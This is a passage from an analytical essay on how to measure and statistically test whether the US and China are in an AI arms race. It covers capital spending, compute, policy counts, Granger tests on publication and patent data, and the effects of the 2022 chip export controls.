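The last Tencent figure is the combined total for Tencent and Alibaba minus the 50.5 billion yuan that Alibaba reported. *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, gives the combined total as 131.9 billion yuan.

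If both companies keep up their third-quarter pace, they will spend about $66 billion this year. Baidu might add $6 billion; Crowdfund Insider's *Chinese Tech Giants Ramp Up AI Spending But Trail US Peers* puts its second-quarter spending at 11.4 billion yuan. If ByteDance spends $70 billion, the Chinese total is about $140 billion, well above Capital Group's $118 billion. But if ByteDance raised its December plan by only a quarter, to 200 billion yuan, the total is closer to $100 billion. The best current comparison is therefore $720–740 billion for four American firms against $100–140 billion for four Chinese ones, a ratio somewhere between five and seven to one.

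The Chinese figure for 2025 is plausible but impossible to confirm from filings. Alibaba spent about $14 billion from April to December, and Tencent said it would exceed its 2024 total of about $11 billion. That leaves up to $32 billion for ByteDance, Baidu and Alibaba's first quarter. Since $70 billion would be more than double ByteDance's 2025 spending, that spending was below $35 billion, which is roughly consistent with the remainder.

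The timing of Chinese spending is another problem. According to KrASIA, a business news site, Alibaba's spending fell from 38.7 billion yuan in the June quarter of 2025 to 26.9 billion in the March quarter of 2026, then rose to 67.7 billion in the next. Alibaba attributed the jump partly to the timing of its orders. Tencent paid out about 59.3 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, and according to NextFin News, 51.4 billion of that was prepayment for compute. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) reported that a Tencent executive called such payments abnormally high in both the second and third quarters. A test for reactions with a one-quarter lag would therefore partly measure when Tencent's payments were due.

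American capital spending can both overstate and understate AI effort. It includes things that have little to do with AI, such as Amazon's warehouses and delivery vans. A crude correction is to subtract Vanguard's 2023 figure of $154 billion, which predates most of the current build-out, from its 2026 figure of $777 billion. That still leaves about $620 billion. But the totals also omit some of the data centers that companies increasingly use. Meta has been expanding such arrangements, including a July deal with the asset manager BlackRock, so its true spending is higher than it reports, as Fitzgerald pointed out in the July edition of the scoreboard on Platformonomics. Epoch AI's measure counts cash payments for property and equipment, so it omits new finance leases, which cost little at signing but commit a company to years of payments.

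American firms also spend some of this money abroad. In late 2025 Google announced $6.4 billion of cloud infrastructure in Germany, and Microsoft pledged $17.5 billion for India. A researcher who treats firms as the actors would count these investments in the American total, but one interested in what the US government could draw on in a crisis might leave them out.

### Private investment and public money

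The gap between the United States and China is far wider in private investment, meaning venture capital and similar funding for AI companies. Stanford HAI puts it at $285.9 billion for the United States and $12.4 billion for China in 2025, a ratio of 23 to 1. The data come from the company Quid and run annually from 2013, so each country has thirteen observations.

This measure fits the way America funds AI much better than the way China does. It misses what Alibaba and ByteDance spend from their own profits, and it misses China's government guidance funds, state-initiated investment funds that put an estimated $184 billion into AI firms between 2000 and 2023. Spread evenly over those years, that is a little under $8 billion a year, and adding it to China's 2025 figure would cut the ratio to about 14 to 1. If the funds invested all of it in the last ten years of the period, the ratio would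 be about 9 to 1. Counting this money would narrow the gap a great deal but not close it. However, the estimate is a single total that stops in 2023, so it cannot supply the missing values in a yearly series.

A few deals can also shift the American figure for private investment. OpenAI's $40 billion funding round in 2025 was more than three times China's private investment for that year. Adding private investment to capital spending would count some dollars twice, because AI labs pass much of what they raise to cloud companies, which use it to build data centers.

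Public funding has no good matching pair of figures. The $20.4 billion for the United States counts contracts and grants, whereas the Chinese numbers in circulation are mostly announcements. China announced a $138 billion state venture fund in March 2025, but it covers other advanced technologies as well as AI. Bakhtiarifard, Tözün and colleagues (2026), in *Neglecting the Sustainability of AI is Fuelling a Global AI Arms Race*, list an $8 billion national AI fund and an $11 billion fund from a state-owned bank, ICBC. Funds like these can take years to spend their money, and some never spend all of it. Local subsidies are harder still to track. (Military AI budgets have their own problems of secrecy and definition.)

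China leads North America on one measure of public effort, the number of state-backed AI supercomputers. Stanford HAI, using Epoch AI's data, counts 85 in China and 41 in North America by 2025, in an annual series that starts in 2010. But the count doesn't account for their size, and private companies own most of the world's large-scale AI compute.

### Compute

Installed compute is a closer measure than money of what a rival might fear. Epoch AI tracks who owns the main AI chips and converts them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI processor. By this measure, five American companies held 71 percent of the world's tracked AI compute at the end of 2025. The *Foreign Affairs* estimate was close to that for the whole United States and around 10 percent for China. Epoch's series is quarterly but starts only in 2022, so it has at most sixteen observations, and coverage is thin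 before 2023. It also records who owns the chips rather than who uses them.

Other measures of computing capacity give very different ratios. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 53.7 gigawatts of installed data center capacity in the United States and 31.9 in China, a ratio of 1.7 to 1. Oninvest's *Who will be out of work* counts more than 5,000 data centers in the United States and 449 in China, a ratio of about 11 to 1.

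The gigawatt figures include ordinary data centers, and they measure power supply rather than the chips inside. JPMorganChase cites estimates that as many as 80 percent of China's data centers may be idle, largely because advanced servers are scarce. If four-fifths of Chinese capacity were idle, and none of America's, the ratio of American to Chinese capacity in use would be about 8 to 1, much closer to the ratio for chips. Gigawatts might therefore overstate what China can run today, even if they are a fair measure of what it is preparing for.

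Training compute, the processing that goes into building a single model, is the hardest of these to compare. Leading labs rarely disclose it, so any series consists of estimates that arrive irregularly, one model at a time. For two comparable models from 2024, Bakhtiarifard and colleagues give about 30.8 million hours of processing on Nvidia H100s for Meta's Llama 3.1 and about 2.8 million on the scaled-down H800s for DeepSeek's V3. By this measure, DeepSeek was making about a tenth of Meta's effort, yet it alarmed American officials a few weeks later. Counting models avoids the secrecy but ignores their size. The AI Index, as reported by Quartz, counted 50 notable American models and 30 Chinese ones in 2025.

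### Counting policies

If governments are the actors, their policies are the obvious thing to count. *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (Fattorini, Maslej and colleagues, 2024) has annual indicators for up to 36 countries, including AI laws, national strategies and mentions of AI in legislatures. But the series covers only 2017 to 2023, which gives seven observations per country, and the counts provide little evidence about whether governments are racing.

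National AI strategies are the least useful measure of effort. China published one in 2017 and the United States published its latest in July 2025, so counting which countries have a strategy can't show further changes in their effort. Stanford HAI treats strategies as evidence of intent rather than progress. Its count of witnesses speaking about AI at congressional hearings does at least change, rising from 5 in 2017 to 102 in 2025. China has no good equivalent, because its full legislature meets only briefly each year and ministries issue much of its AI policy.

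Counts also give every policy the same weight, so China's 2025 rule on labeling AI-generated content would count as much as an American ban on selling chips. A government that wants to go faster may also repeal rules. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded earlier AI directives with the stated goal of American dominance, which would show up as less activity in a tally of rules in force. A short list of dated policies that target the other country would be more useful than any of these totals.

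### Prices, rented chips and capability

Changes in exchange rates can make spending appear to grow when it hasn't. In February 2025 Alibaba announced a plan to spend 380 billion yuan over three years. Bakhtiarifard and colleagues value the plan at $52 billion and Crowdfund Insider values it at $57 billion, nearly 10 percent more for the same number of yuan. Changes over time are therefore safer to measure in each country's own currency.

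Comparing levels is harder, because a yuan buys more construction and labor in China than its dollar equivalent buys in the United States. Suppose that Chinese firms spend $120 billion, 60 percent of it on chips at world prices and the rest on things that cost half as much in China. Their spending would be worth $168 billion at American prices, and the gap with the American figure of $730 billion would shrink from about 6 to 1 to a little over 4 to 1. These shares are invented, and the correction could also go the other way if Chinese firms have to buy domestic chips that provide less computing power for the money. Converting their spending at the exchange rate would then overstate what they get.

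Chip prices also change for everyone at once. Alibaba gave more expensive components as one reason for its higher spending, and Feng mentions rising memory costs at ByteDance. Some of the 2026 spending increase therefore went to higher prices rather than more compute. Since American firms buy memory too, a price shock could raise spending in both countries without either reacting to the other.

Capital spending figures can count rented compute toward the wrong country. When a Chinese company rents chips in a foreign data center, the capital spending belongs to the owner, who may be American, and the Chinese company records only a running cost. Epoch AI's ownership data have the same problem, since they assign chips to the owner rather than the user. JPMorganChase notes that Congress has been considering tighter rules on remote access to AI compute, so legislators apparently think the practice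 matters, but a researcher still wouldn't know how many chips to count toward China instead of the owner's country.

Even perfect data on inputs would not measure capability. In March 2026, according to Quartz, the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percentage points in the AI Index's comparison, despite the huge gap in investment. The arms race claim is about effort, so it still makes sense to measure effort. But governments may respond to what a rival's models can do rather than to what they cost, as Washington did with DeepSeek. A researcher could therefore measure the rival's arms and the response differently, for example by testing whether American spending rises after Chinese models improve, though this would add more combinations to try.

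### When controls cap the response

American export controls create a bias that no accounting fix can remove. Chinese purchases equal the smaller of what Chinese firms want and what they can get. Suppose China wants half as many chips as the United States buys, but controls cap its purchases at 100 units. As American purchases rise from 200 to 300 to 400, Chinese demand rises from 100 to 150 to 200, but Chinese purchases stay at 100. A regression would put China's reaction coefficient at zero, although the true value is 0.5. If Washington then raised the cap to 200, Chinese purchases would double in a quarter with no change in American purchases, and the regression would again miss the reaction.

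Alibaba's plans offer evidence that the cap matters. In November 2026 its chief executive, Wu Yongming, said that changing compute policies around the world might lead the company to lower its long-term computing target and overall investment plan (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*). He also said that new export rules would affect the following year's products, and that he expected the company's heaviest investment in 2027 and early 2028. *Alibaba Cloud* (Sean, 2026) describes a 20-gigawatt plan that may shrink until Alibaba's own chips ship. Such a cut would look like restraint in the spending data, although Wu was describing a company short of supply.

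Tencent's case is less clear. In 2025 it blamed chip restrictions for lower spending, but a quarter later it said it had enough processors for its own needs, according to KrASIA's *Tencent tempers AI spending as profits rise for a twelfth straight quarter*. Perhaps the restrictions did not limit Tencent's spending, or perhaps the company did not want to worry its investors. Researchers therefore cannot assume that every Chinese company with low spending wanted to compete but was prevented.

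Export controls can even raise spending. JPMorganChase describes Chinese chipmakers getting around the ban on the best lithography machines by using older equipment and more manufacturing steps, which costs more and yields fewer chips. So Chinese firms might spend more and still end up with less compute.

Researchers can partly remedy this by looking at things that American controls do not cap directly. ByteDance set out to borrow $20 billion and raised the loan to $29.6 billion when banks offered more, although it said only that the money was for general corporate use. Feng reports that ByteDance is also giving domestic chips a larger share of its budget. Orders for Chinese chips, borrowing and new data center sites all give some indication of how much compute firms want, even when they cannot buy it from Nvidia.

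No single measure suits all five hypotheses, and a researcher should pick one for each before looking at any results.

| Hypothesis | Most suitable measure | Why it suits | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual reaction | Quarterly capital spending by firm, checked against installed compute | Both sides have figures, and domestic rivals can go in the same regression | Capped purchases, prepayments and guesses about ByteDance |
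| One-sided reaction | For China, orders for domestic chips, borrowing and data center sites; for the United States, dated policies aimed at China | Controls cap these Chinese efforts less directly, and Washington acts mostly through rules | Firms may borrow or build for other reasons |
| Separate domestic drives | Capital spending by firm, with local subsidies where known | Each firm's spending can be compared with its own profits and its rivals at home | Most local subsidies are hidden |
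| Common cause | Annual private investment in many countries | It includes countries outside the rivalry | A few giant deals, and state money left out |
| Race started by talk | Dated policies and public money actually spent | These can show whether action followed the talk | Announced funds may be more talk |

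## Testing for joint movement and mutual reaction in the data

Capital Group estimates that large American technology firms will increase their capital spending by about 86 percent from 2025 to 2026, and large Chinese ones by about 107 percent. This is co-movement, meaning that two series rise or fall together, whatever the cause. An arms race would produce it, but so would any of the other four explanations.

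### One year of growth fits every explanation

American firms add $366 billion to the $425 billion they spent in 2025, and Chinese firms add $61 billion to their $57 billion. Richardson's yearly equations can reproduce both increases exactly in at least five ways.

| Explanation | Why American firms add $366 billion | Why Chinese firms add $61 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual reaction | They add $6.42 for every dollar China spent in 2025 | They add 14 cents for every dollar America spent in 2025 |
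| One-sided reaction by China | They add 86 cents for every dollar they spent themselves | They add 14 cents for every dollar America spent |
| Separate domestic drives | They add 86 cents for every dollar they spent themselves | They add $1.07 for every dollar they spent themselves |
| Common cause | Better AI makes $366 billion of extra building worthwhile | The same advance makes $61 billion worthwhile |
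| Race started by talk | As in mutual reaction, but the response was zero before the talk | As in mutual reaction, but the response was zero before the talk |

Every row fits perfectly because it has one adjustable number per country and only one increase per country to explain. The American response of $6.42 is so large mostly because American spending is much larger than Chinese spending. The same figures would fit a rule under which American spending grows 0.8 percent for every 1 percent that Chinese spending grows, which seems much more plausible as a description of how a country plans.

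Growth estimates also vary by forecaster. Moody's, the credit rating agency, expects Chinese spending to rise from about $65 billion to at least $140 billion, or by at least 115 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026). In *Examining China's AI Financing*, Rhodium Group expects it to double. Forecasts for 2026 have also changed a great deal during the year. In May, Evertiq's *AI boom pushes hyperscaler CapEx towards USD 830 billion in 2026* (2026) reported that the research firm TrendForce had raised its growth forecast for nine American and Chinese firms from 61 to 79 percent. By October the forecast was 106 percent, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. The May and October forecasts both imply a 2025 total of about $464 billion, so only the 2026 figure was revised.

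Whether Chinese or American spending is growing faster depends on the period measured. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 reported figures from the investment bank Jefferies that put spending growth in the second quarter of 2026 at 105 percent for Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu combined and 88 percent for the three big American cloud businesses. Over the previous four quarters, however, Chinese spending grew by 30 percent and American spending by 76 percent. A researcher who used only the second quarter would conclude that Chinese spending was growing faster, but much of that quarter's growth came from Tencent's prepayments.

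### Growth rates and common trends

The first step is to compare growth rates rather than levels, because the levels of any two booming series will be almost perfectly correlated. Two countries whose spending grows steadily at 86 and 107 percent a year for seven years have a correlation of 0.998 in levels, even if neither is reacting to the other. Suppose instead that country A's spending grows by 60 percent one year and 110 percent the next, and keeps alternating, while country B's does the reverse. Their growth rates have a correlation of −1, since each country speeds up when the other slows down. But if both start at 100, their levels over seven years still have a correlation of 0.99.

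Turning points are also easier to see in growth rates than in a steeply rising line. Vanguard's American series shows growth of 35 percent in 2021, 21 percent in 2022, −3 percent in 2023, 56 percent in 2024, 73 percent in 2025 and 87 percent in 2026, though the 2026 figure is partly a forecast. A comparable Chinese series could show whether Chinese growth turned up before or after 2024.

Growth rates can still share a trend, for instance if better AI makes investment more attractive everywhere. Subtracting average growth to remove the trend fails with only two countries, because their deviations from the average are always equal and opposite. The average of 86 and 107 is 96.5, so the United States is 10.5 points below the average and China is 10.5 points above it.

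The trend therefore has to come from countries outside the rivalry, but those countries are not fully independent of it. American firms build data centers in Germany and India, so growth there partly reflects American decisions. Removing the trend can also remove a real reaction between the rivals. If they push each other upward at a steady pace and other countries happen to grow at the same pace, the test will miss the reaction. Removing the trend thus makes a positive result more convincing but a negative one less so.

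### Lags, directions and controls

With growth rates in hand, a researcher can estimate an equation for American growth, u, using the previous two periods of American growth and of Chinese growth, v:

u(t) = c + a₁u(t−1) + a₂u(t−2) + b₁v(t−1) + b₂v(t−2) + e(t)

The coefficients b₁ and b₂ measure how much past Chinese growth adds to the prediction. A test for Granger causality asks whether the past of one series helps to predict another beyond what the other's own past predicts. It does this by estimating the equation with and without the two Chinese terms and comparing the sums of squared errors:

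F = [(S₀ − S₁)/2] / [S₁/(n − 5)]

S₀ is the sum without the Chinese terms, S₁ is the sum with them, n is the number of usable observations, and 5 is the number of coefficients. If 25 observations give an S₀ of 100 and an S₁ of 70, F is 4.3. That is above 3.5, which F would exceed by chance only one time in twenty. The researcher still has to check the signs of b₁ and b₂, because F can also be high when American growth falls after Chinese growth rises, which is the opposite of an arms race.

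The right lag depends on how firms make decisions. A company might change its spending guidance within weeks of a rival's announcement but take a year or more to build a data center, so the same reaction could appear at different lags in guidance and in spending. Researchers should choose the lags before seeing any results. Someone who tries four lag lengths on two measures of spending runs eight tests in each direction. If the tests were independent and each used a 5 percent significance level, the chance of at least one false positive in a given direction would be 34 percent.

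A second equation, with u and v swapped, tests whether American growth predicts Chinese growth. A researcher who wants to claim that only one side reacts has to test the difference between the two estimates, because one can pass the 5 percent threshold and the other just miss it even when they are nearly the same size.

Both equations include controls for demand and technical progress. Cloud revenue is an obvious measure of demand, but it works less well for China because Alibaba and Tencent can also earn back AI spending through advertising and online shopping. Jefferies found that the Chinese firms' capital spending in the second quarter of 2026 was 176 percent of their cloud revenue, compared with 130 percent for the American firms, but the higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the Chinese firms are spending without customers. For Alibaba and Tencent, total revenue or profits would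 be a better control.

Technical progress is harder to control for because a government or firm may be reacting to part of it. If American firms built more because DeepSeek's models improved, a control for the quality of the world's best models would absorb some of that reaction. Omitting the control would attribute to rivalry some of the growth that technical progress caused in both countries. The best option is probably to report results with and without the control and treat the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty.

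The last step is to test for breaks, since two countries may start reacting to each other only partway through the data. A regression across the whole period would average the years before and after such a change, and could easily show a weak reaction that describes neither period. A Chow test checks whether separate lines for the years before and after a candidate break fit much better than a single line. The American series has an obvious candidate between 2023, when spending fell, and 2024, when it jumped. But there are only three annual growth rates after 2023, too few to estimate the later period separately.

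### How many observations the test needs

Vanguard's seven annual figures give six growth rates. The two-lag equation needs two earlier growth rates for each observation, which leaves four usable years. The equation has five coefficients, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly. Controls for demand and technical progress raise the number to seven.

A researcher would need 27 usable years to have 20 more observations than coefficients, and that would still be a small sample. Lags use up another two years and calculating growth uses up one, so the series would have to cover 30 years. An annual series that began in 2020 would reach that length in 2049.

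Quarterly data would reach 30 observations by mid-2027. Epoch AI's quarterly series on compute has at most 16 so far, which leaves 13 usable observations for estimating seven coefficients. Even with 30, a test would often miss a real reaction. Suppose that, after accounting for everything else, the correlation between one side's past growth and the other's current growth is 0.4, which would be a fairly strong reaction. A test would need about 50 usable observations, or more than twelve years of quarterly data, to detect it four times in five. Quarterly observations also provide less information than the same number of independent observations, because one decision to build a data center affects spending for several quarters.

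Treating each firm as a separate series gives more rows of data. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft face the same chip prices and investors, so three firms provide much less information than three unrelated countries would.

### Hung's test on publication shares

The closest thing to a reaction test on real AI data uses academic papers, which have a much longer record than capital spending. *Trajectories and Comparative Analysis of Global Countries Dominating AI Publications, 2000-2025* (Hung, 2025) measures each country's share of the world's AI publications, dividing credit for joint papers among their countries. The American share fell from 27.6 percent in 2000 to 12.0 percent in 2025, while China's rose from 4.9 to 35.9 percent.

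Hung ran Granger tests on China, the United States, the European Union and India, each with 26 annual observations. He tested each series as a predictor of each of the other three, which gives twelve directed pairs. The p-value is the chance of a result at least this strong if the predictor adds nothing.

| Predictor | Predicted share | p-value | Below 0.05 | Below 0.0042 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | 0.017 | Yes | No |
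| China | United States | 0.061 | No | No |
| European Union | United States | 0.039 | Yes | No |
| The other nine pairs | | Above 0.05 | No | No |

The p-values for China's reaction to the United States and the United States' reaction to China are too close to show a real difference between the two, although the results at first appear to suggest that only China reacts.

Two of the three limits Hung states concern the number of observations and the number of tests. With only 26 observations, the tests have little power, so the nine other pairs may include real links that the tests missed. Hung also ran twelve tests without correcting for their number. At the 5 percent threshold, twelve tests produce 0.6 false positives on average, and if they were independent there would be about a 12 percent chance of two or more. The usual Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by twelve, giving a threshold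 of 0.0042, which none of the results meets.

The most serious limit is that shares must sum to 100 percent. Suppose China publishes 20 percent more papers every year and every other country's output stays the same. When China has 5 percent of the world's papers, its growth expands the total by 1 percent, so the American share shrinks by about 1 percent of its size. When China has 30 percent, the total grows by 6 percent and the American share shrinks by nearly 6 percent. China's past share therefore helps to predict the American share, even though American output has not changed. Likewise, the past American share helps to predict China's if American output grows more slowly than the rest of the world's.

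This effect probably appears in Hung's data. The three largest yearly falls in the American share, in 2004, 2006 and 2022, all came in years when China's share rose. For the Granger tests, he also rescaled the shares to sum to 100 percent across only twelve countries and blocs, which makes each share depend even more on the others.

Hung also ran the tests on the shares rather than on their growth, and he does not report the number of lags or whether he checked the shares for wandering trends. China's share climbed to 28.7 percent in 2010, fell to 17.0 percent by 2015 and then more than doubled. Standard Granger tests on series that wander like this can produce too many false positives. Hung treats his results as a source of hypotheses, which seems right. The obvious next step would be to repeat the tests on growth in the number of papers, which, unlike the shares, does not have to sum to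 a fixed total.

Hung's Chow tests, which are perhaps more informative, put the largest break in trend at 2012 for China, the European Union and India, and at 2006 for the United States and Japan. The shared 2012 break points to a common cause, and deep learning, the method behind modern AI, took off around then. But Hung found only one break per country, and China's marks the end of its first surge in publishing rather than the start of its current one.

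### What papers and patents imply about reaction

*A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* (Ish, Lohn and Curriden, 2019) counts papers rather than shares, which avoids the problem that shares must add up to 100 percent. Its data come from a search of the Scopus database for 64 AI terms and cover the United States from 1962 to 2018 and China from 1981 to 2018. American output grew by about 11 percent a year throughout. Chinese output grew by about 34 percent a year until it matched the American total between 2008 and 2009, and by about 7.5 percent a year after that.

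If American researchers or their funders had been reacting to Chinese output, American output should have grown faster as China caught up. A single growth rate fits the whole American series well, which is evidence against such a reaction, at least in the number of papers. The evidence is only moderate because the data end a year after China's 2017 national AI plan, and the US government's later response came mainly through chips.

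The Chinese slowdown is more ambiguous. A country that wanted to match its rival would ease off once it had done so. Consistent with this, China's share in Hung's data peaked in 2009, a few years after it passed the American share. But China's share later rose to three times the American share, so matching the United States did not limit it for long. Ish and his colleagues suggest that something else may have constrained both countries, such as the number of journals that accepted AI papers. Their count also leaves out papers in Chinese, and China may publish about as many machine learning papers in Chinese as in English.

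They also compared the two countries' research topics. For each year, they calculated each topic's share of each country's papers, then measured the distance between the two mixes. In the 1990s and 2000s, China's mix generally looked more like the American mix of earlier years than that of the same year, but the gap closed after 2010. As an example of the earlier lag, American institutions published 75 papers on neural networks in 1987, and China first reached that number in 1993.

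This one-sided pattern need not be a reaction to a rival. *Has China caught up to the US in AI research?* (2023) tests for mimetic isomorphism, in which a country that industrialized late copies the leader's policies and practices. Researchers copy methods that work, whether the leader is an enemy or an ally. One way to tell imitation from rivalry would be to check whether South Korean or Canadian researchers followed American topics with a similar lag. Ish and colleagues found no clear sign of when competition between the United States and China began, and concluded that the two research communities seemed closely linked and unaffected by relations between their governments.

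Patents reflect commercial effort more closely than papers do. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, trained a language model to identify AI patents from their text. Between 2014 and 2023, AI's share of all patents granted rose from 3 to 20.5 percent in China and from 15 to 21.2 percent in the United States. In 2023, China granted 183,302 AI patents and the United States granted 48,197.

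Convergence like this could come from China chasing the United States or from one technology spreading through two economies at different times. The patent counts fit mutual reaction badly, because American patenting declined, in AI and in other fields, after China overtook the United States in yearly AI patents in 2020. But patent offices often take years to grant a patent, so the grant dates reflect decisions firms made well before 2020.

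Fang and his colleagues found that American and Chinese patents have increasingly cited each other since about 2005, even after adjusting for how many patents each country had available to cite. Compared with their own country's other patents, Chinese AI patents rely more on American work and American AI patents rely less on Chinese work. These links suggest that an American advance could raise Chinese activity without any rivalry, because Chinese inventors can build on it. They do not rule out a race, since rivals can learn from each other while they compete.

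The patent data could support a better test than Hung's, because AI's share of a country's own patents can rise in both countries at once. This avoids the constraint that distorted his publication shares. But the Chinese series has only fourteen annual figures, from 2010 to 2023. That would leave eleven usable observations for the five-coefficient equation, too few to detect most real reactions.

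### Estimates on money and compute, and simulated races

No published study appears to estimate reaction coefficients or run a Granger test using data on AI investment or compute. Short time series and poor Chinese data are part of the reason. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data center capacity differ by a factor of fifteen. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) reports that a Chinese government research academy puts China's share of the world's AI computing capacity at 39 percent and the United States' share at 31 percent. By contrast, Epoch AI's chip data put the share of five American companies at 71 percent.

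This disagreement matters less for a reaction test than it might seem, because an estimate that is always fifteen times too low still gives the right growth rate. Errors that change from year to year do distort the test, for instance when a researcher discovers data centers that earlier counts missed. If random errors like these make up half of the variation in measured Chinese growth, the estimated American response will be roughly half its true size, and the test could miss a real reaction.

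Simulations of an AI race are easier to find, but they are a different kind of evidence. *A Game-Theoretic Model of Global AI Development Race* (2024) cites Richardson as an inspiration and follows five countries through ten simulated races. The United States achieved "domination", as defined in the model, in all ten races, China in nine and Germany in seven, while India and Russia never did. The model assumes that countries with small market shares raise their investment faster, so its results cannot show whether real governments or firms behave this way.

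The model also allows several countries to "dominate" the same race, because domination only means reaching a fixed level of return. Its formula makes a country's immediate return fall as it invests more, although the text describes the return as rising. Even without these flaws, how often the United States wins would still reflect the starting values and rules that the modeler chose. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* simulates the two countries' economies, so it cannot supply a measured reaction coefficient either.

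Simulation is more useful for checking how often the two-lag equation would detect a known reaction built into 16 or 30 quarters of artificial data. Adding realistic errors to the simulated Chinese series would show how much poor data affect the detection rate.

*AI Sovereignty* has no numbers to estimate, but its diagram of competition includes a response these tests would miss. In an arms race, a country may try to stop its rival from improving, for instance with export controls, instead of building more itself.

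## Testing responses to dated events

A government can restrict its rival's technology without changing its own AI spending. But it usually has to announce the restrictions on a particular day, so researchers can check whether the rival then did something it would not otherwise have done. This test needs far less data than a regression, but it is easy to get wrong because the United States and China announce so many AI measures that any one of them can look like a response to an earlier one.

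### The event method

If Washington announced technology measures aimed at China at random times, once every four months on average, an American measure would follow any given Chinese announcement within six months 78 percent of the time, even if nobody in Washington had noticed it. Researchers therefore have to choose the event, the kind of response and the time window before they look at the data. Share prices respond within days, rules may take a year, and state funds and factories can take two or three. The window should start when the news gets out, which may be weeks before the official date.

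They then check what the rival had already planned, since only action beyond the plan can count as a response. The rival's stated reasons also help, particularly if internal or legal documents name the other country. Stated reasons are weak evidence by themselves, because officials can win funding by pointing to a foreign threat and avoid trouble by denying that they had another country in mind.

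The last step is to compare the rival with similar countries or firms that the event did not affect. If research spending rises by 30 percent among affected firms and 20 percent among unaffected ones, the event probably explains about 10 percentage points of the rise. Economists call this design difference-in-differences. It works only if spending in the two groups would have grown at the same rate without the event.

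### China's 2017 AI plan

In July 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country the world's leading AI innovation center by 2030, with a core AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan (about $150 billion). The most obvious American response came 19 months later, when President Trump signed an executive order on maintaining American leadership in AI. The order directed agencies to prioritize AI research but provided no new money, and it mentioned strategic competitors without naming China.

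A one-year window would miss the order. Other countries' behavior is a bigger problem for the claim that the United States was reacting to China. Canada announced a national AI strategy in March 2017, before China did, and France and Germany followed in 2018. The United States seems to have joined a general trend late, which is consistent with a common cause.

China's 2017 plan may also have been a response itself. The Obama White House published a national AI research plan in October 2016, and the Chinese planners noted that major developed countries already treated AI as a way to strengthen their competitiveness and security. So the Chinese plan is poor evidence for a reaction in either direction.

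### The October 2022 chip controls

The American chip controls are a much cleaner event. According to CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, news emerged on September 1, 2022, that Washington had blocked Nvidia and AMD from selling their high-end AI chips to China. The full policy followed on October 7 and also restricted equipment for making advanced chips. The Commerce Department justified the controls by saying that China could use the technology to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses.

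That September, national security adviser Jake Sullivan had called for "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, as CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* recounts. Earlier policy had been to stay a certain distance ahead. Sullivan's goal has no such limit, so any Chinese progress becomes a reason to act.

Kot (2025), in *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race*, a master's thesis at Oxford, explains why Washington's restrictions cover all of China rather than just its army. The same chips can run a shopping site or help design a missile, and a government that cannot tell which use a rival intends will tend to prepare for the worse one. Kot argues that the difficulty of telling them apart depends on the rival's economy as well as the technology, and grows when companies have to serve the state's goals and when civilian and military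 industry are closely integrated. In Richardson's terms, Kot is claiming that this difficulty increases the reaction coefficient, so the same Chinese data center provokes a stronger American response if China's army might be able to use it.

Kot's evidence is a history of American export controls on China. After 1989, Washington generally approved technology sales to civilian buyers and refused them to military ones. This distinction became harder to maintain as Xi Jinping promoted "military-civil fusion", which China's 2017 AI plan made a core mission. Private companies made up about 61 percent of the known suppliers in a sample of the Chinese military's AI contracts from 2020. Between May 2019 and March 2025, the number of Chinese organizations on Washington's Entity List, a trade blacklist, for supporting China's military rose from 132 to 712. These additions made up 66 percent of all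 new Chinese listings. The October 2022 rule went further by dropping the distinction between civilian and military buyers.

The sequence fits the argument, but hostility could explain it just as well. In the 1980s the United States knowingly helped China's military because both countries opposed the Soviet Union, so it did not need to tell civilian buyers from military ones. Kot acknowledges that a growing sense of threat could cause both the controls and the belief that Chinese companies serve the military. The listing counts are also weaker evidence than they look, because the Commerce Department needs a national security or foreign policy ground to list anyone and would probably cite the military even if its main motive were economic. The thesis covers only American perceptions of China, so it cannot show that Beijing reacts for the same reason.

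### China's money and its older plans

China's main state chip fund raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion ($47.5 billion) in May 2024, 19 months after the October 2022 controls. If the third round had grown by the same percentage as the second, it would have raised about 300 billion yuan, so only about 44 billion exceeds the earlier trend. That trend may already include some reaction, because the 2019 round came after American restrictions on the Chinese telecom companies ZTE and Huawei. The United States and the European Union also launched large chip subsidies in 2022 and 2023, so a bigger Chinese fund was not unusual.

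The strongest case that China was not reacting comes from CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. In September 2015, an official Chinese roadmap set the goal of largely replacing imports with Chinese products in key industries by 2025. The ZTE restrictions, which began the current era of chip controls, came more than two years later, in April 2018.

But setting a goal does not show how hard a country is working toward it. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* reports that domestic chips still met only about 30 percent of Chinese demand in 2025, far below target, and that customers had been slow to adopt the more advanced Chinese products. The controls then spurred governments and industry to act. Commentary translated in ChinaTalk's *China Responds to Chip Export Controls* shows how this could work. It urged chip factories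 to make support for Chinese materials and equipment their top goal, even for older chips that the rules did not cover. American controls gave Chinese buyers a reason to accept products they had avoided, which years of official plans had failed to do.

### What trade, firm and patent data show

*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026) used monthly trade data from January 2017 to August 2024 to study four waves of American export controls. It compared exports of controlled products to China with exports of other products and exports to other destinations. American chip exports to China fell by 21 percent. Other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.5 billion a year. The European Union's rose by 139 percent and Japan's by 65 percent. The increase after the October 2022 wave alone was 28 percent.

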